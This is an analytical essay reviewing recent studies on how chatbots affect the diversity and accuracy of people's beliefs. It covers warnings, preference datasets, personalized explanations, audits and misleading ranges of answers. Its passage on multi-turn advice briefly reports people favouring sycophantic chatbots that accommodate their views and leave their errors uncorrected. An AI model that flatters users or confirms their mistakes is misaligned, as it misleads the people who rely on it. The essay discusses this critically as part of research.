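General warnings may lower trust without helping people decide when to trust an answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants detailed explanations of the risks of using language models for health information, and others only a standard disclaimer. The explanations lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a similar result for hedged wording, which made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. Such warnings and hedges would keep people's risk judgments varied by weakening the influence of correct answers as well as wrong ones.

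*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people learned how reliable an assistant was when researchers told them the right answers, but not otherwise. Someone who asks an assistant about the chance of a reactor accident will probably never learn whether the estimate was accurate.

### Training on varied preferences

Developers often train chatbots on preference data, a record of which answer people liked best out of several. If the answers are all alike, people's choices reveal little about how their preferences differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, but a developer can't learn this if every reply is secular.

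Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, participants chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express different values, and their preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models were given the same requests in English, their answers nearly always favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security. By the researchers' measure, those answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

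The researchers then asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". At least one of the four answers expressed traditional values for 60 percent of requests, compared with only 15 percent when models wrote the answers independently.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. People chose the best of four answers to an opening question, which the researchers often supplied, then wrote follow-up questions and chose among four answers to each. For the opening question, three of the answers came from the method and the fourth was a model's ordinary answer. At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see how much people disagree.

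The evidence that more varied answers improve training comes from a separate test on requests from an older dataset. GPT-4o chose the answer that best fitted a particular value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. Fine-tuning hardly moved the models toward that value when the answers were written independently. With the new method, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the originals in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the test does not show that people would notice the difference, or what training on Community Alignment itself would do to a commercial chatbot.

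Preference data could help developers decide what an answer about a hazard should cover, such as whether it mentions justice for farmworkers as well as expected deaths. But it is a poor guide to probabilities; if parents who fear a vaccine prefer answers that exaggerate its side effects, a chatbot trained on their preferences would learn to exaggerate the side effects too.

### Personalized answers

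A chatbot can give everyone the same conclusion but personalize the explanation, or it can change the conclusion to suit the user. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested personalized explanations with 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants rated how strongly they believed true and false statements about topics such as immigration and inflation. They then saw responses from either three other people or two other people and a chatbot, and could change their ratings. The researchers told the chatbot whether each statement was true and had it adapt its sources and style of argument to the reader.

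People who saw the chatbot's message moved 0.35 points toward the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for the others. The experiment can't show that personalization helped, because every accurate chatbot message was personalized. If it did help, it probably made beliefs more alike, since every reader's chatbot argued for the same conclusion.

Participants also chose whose responses to see in the next round. About 70 percent of those who could follow the chatbot did so at least once, and they also seemed to follow people with more accurate beliefs than the comparison group did. Part of that difference may come from the researchers' calculation, which left out the most accurate source each participant followed. For someone who followed the chatbot, that source was the chatbot, so all the people they followed still counted. Everyone else lost their most accurate person, which made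 their remaining choices look worse.

A chatbot that changed its conclusion to suit each person would preserve more of people's differences, but could also confirm their mistakes. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people received advice about donating money. The human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population, while the chatbot came to resemble them by accommodating their views. People rated the more sycophantic advisers as less manipulative, so they may welcome a chatbot that doesn't correct their errors.

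### Repeated audits

Regular audits would show whether chatbots' answers about major hazards were changing or becoming more alike. Kauk needed only 3,330 requests, all started on one day, and published the prompts, answers and code so that others can repeat the study. For each hazard, a fuller audit would record:

- the product, model version, date, country and language, and whether the chatbot searched the web
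- the exact question, with versions worded in opposite directions and versions from users who express different opinions
- the full answers, including any estimates, ranges, causes and sources
- the range of expert estimates at the time, and the evidence behind them

The auditors would have to ask each question many times because a model's answers vary by chance. On Kauk's figures, this variation has a standard deviation of roughly 4 points for one model's answers about AI risk. If auditors averaged five answers on each date, a change would have to exceed about 5 points to stand out from chance. With 50 answers on each date, it would have to exceed only about 1.6 points.

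Most of the audits described earlier covered a single point in time. Full Fact's before-and-after test came closer to a repeated audit, but it did not cover estimates of major hazards. Companies may run similar checks privately, but outsiders would need the results to tell whether a shift in public beliefs followed a change in a chatbot.

An audit could also make the problem worse. If a public body scored chatbots against one official figure, every company would have a reason to train its model to give that figure, and the models would share any error in it. Publishing the chatbots' answers and how they have changed, without ranking the companies, would give companies less reason to do this.

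### When a wider range misleads

More varied answers are not always better. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a stated context, and notes that making a model's output more random adds more incoherence than novelty. For a question about a hazard, the relevant context is how much uncertainty the evidence leaves.

Randomly varying the answers would also do little to keep people's beliefs varied, because differences between answers hardly affect the spread of beliefs when people move only a fifth of the way toward the answer they get. Individual readers would get much less accurate answers.

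Where the evidence is settled, a chatbot can report the range of expert opinion and still give a clear answer. Specialists broadly agree that vaccines don't cause autism, though websites make many different claims about it. A chatbot that gave those claims equal space would repeat the fault in Grok's answer about climate change. It could also do practical harm. Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which conflicting health information confused people and weakened their intentions to look after their health.

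Cases are harder when people disagree about whether the evidence is settled, or when the evidence is changing quickly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a chatbot could reasonably have reported that between 10 and 34 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. If it had kept giving that range after better data narrowed the estimate, it would have overstated the remaining uncertainty.
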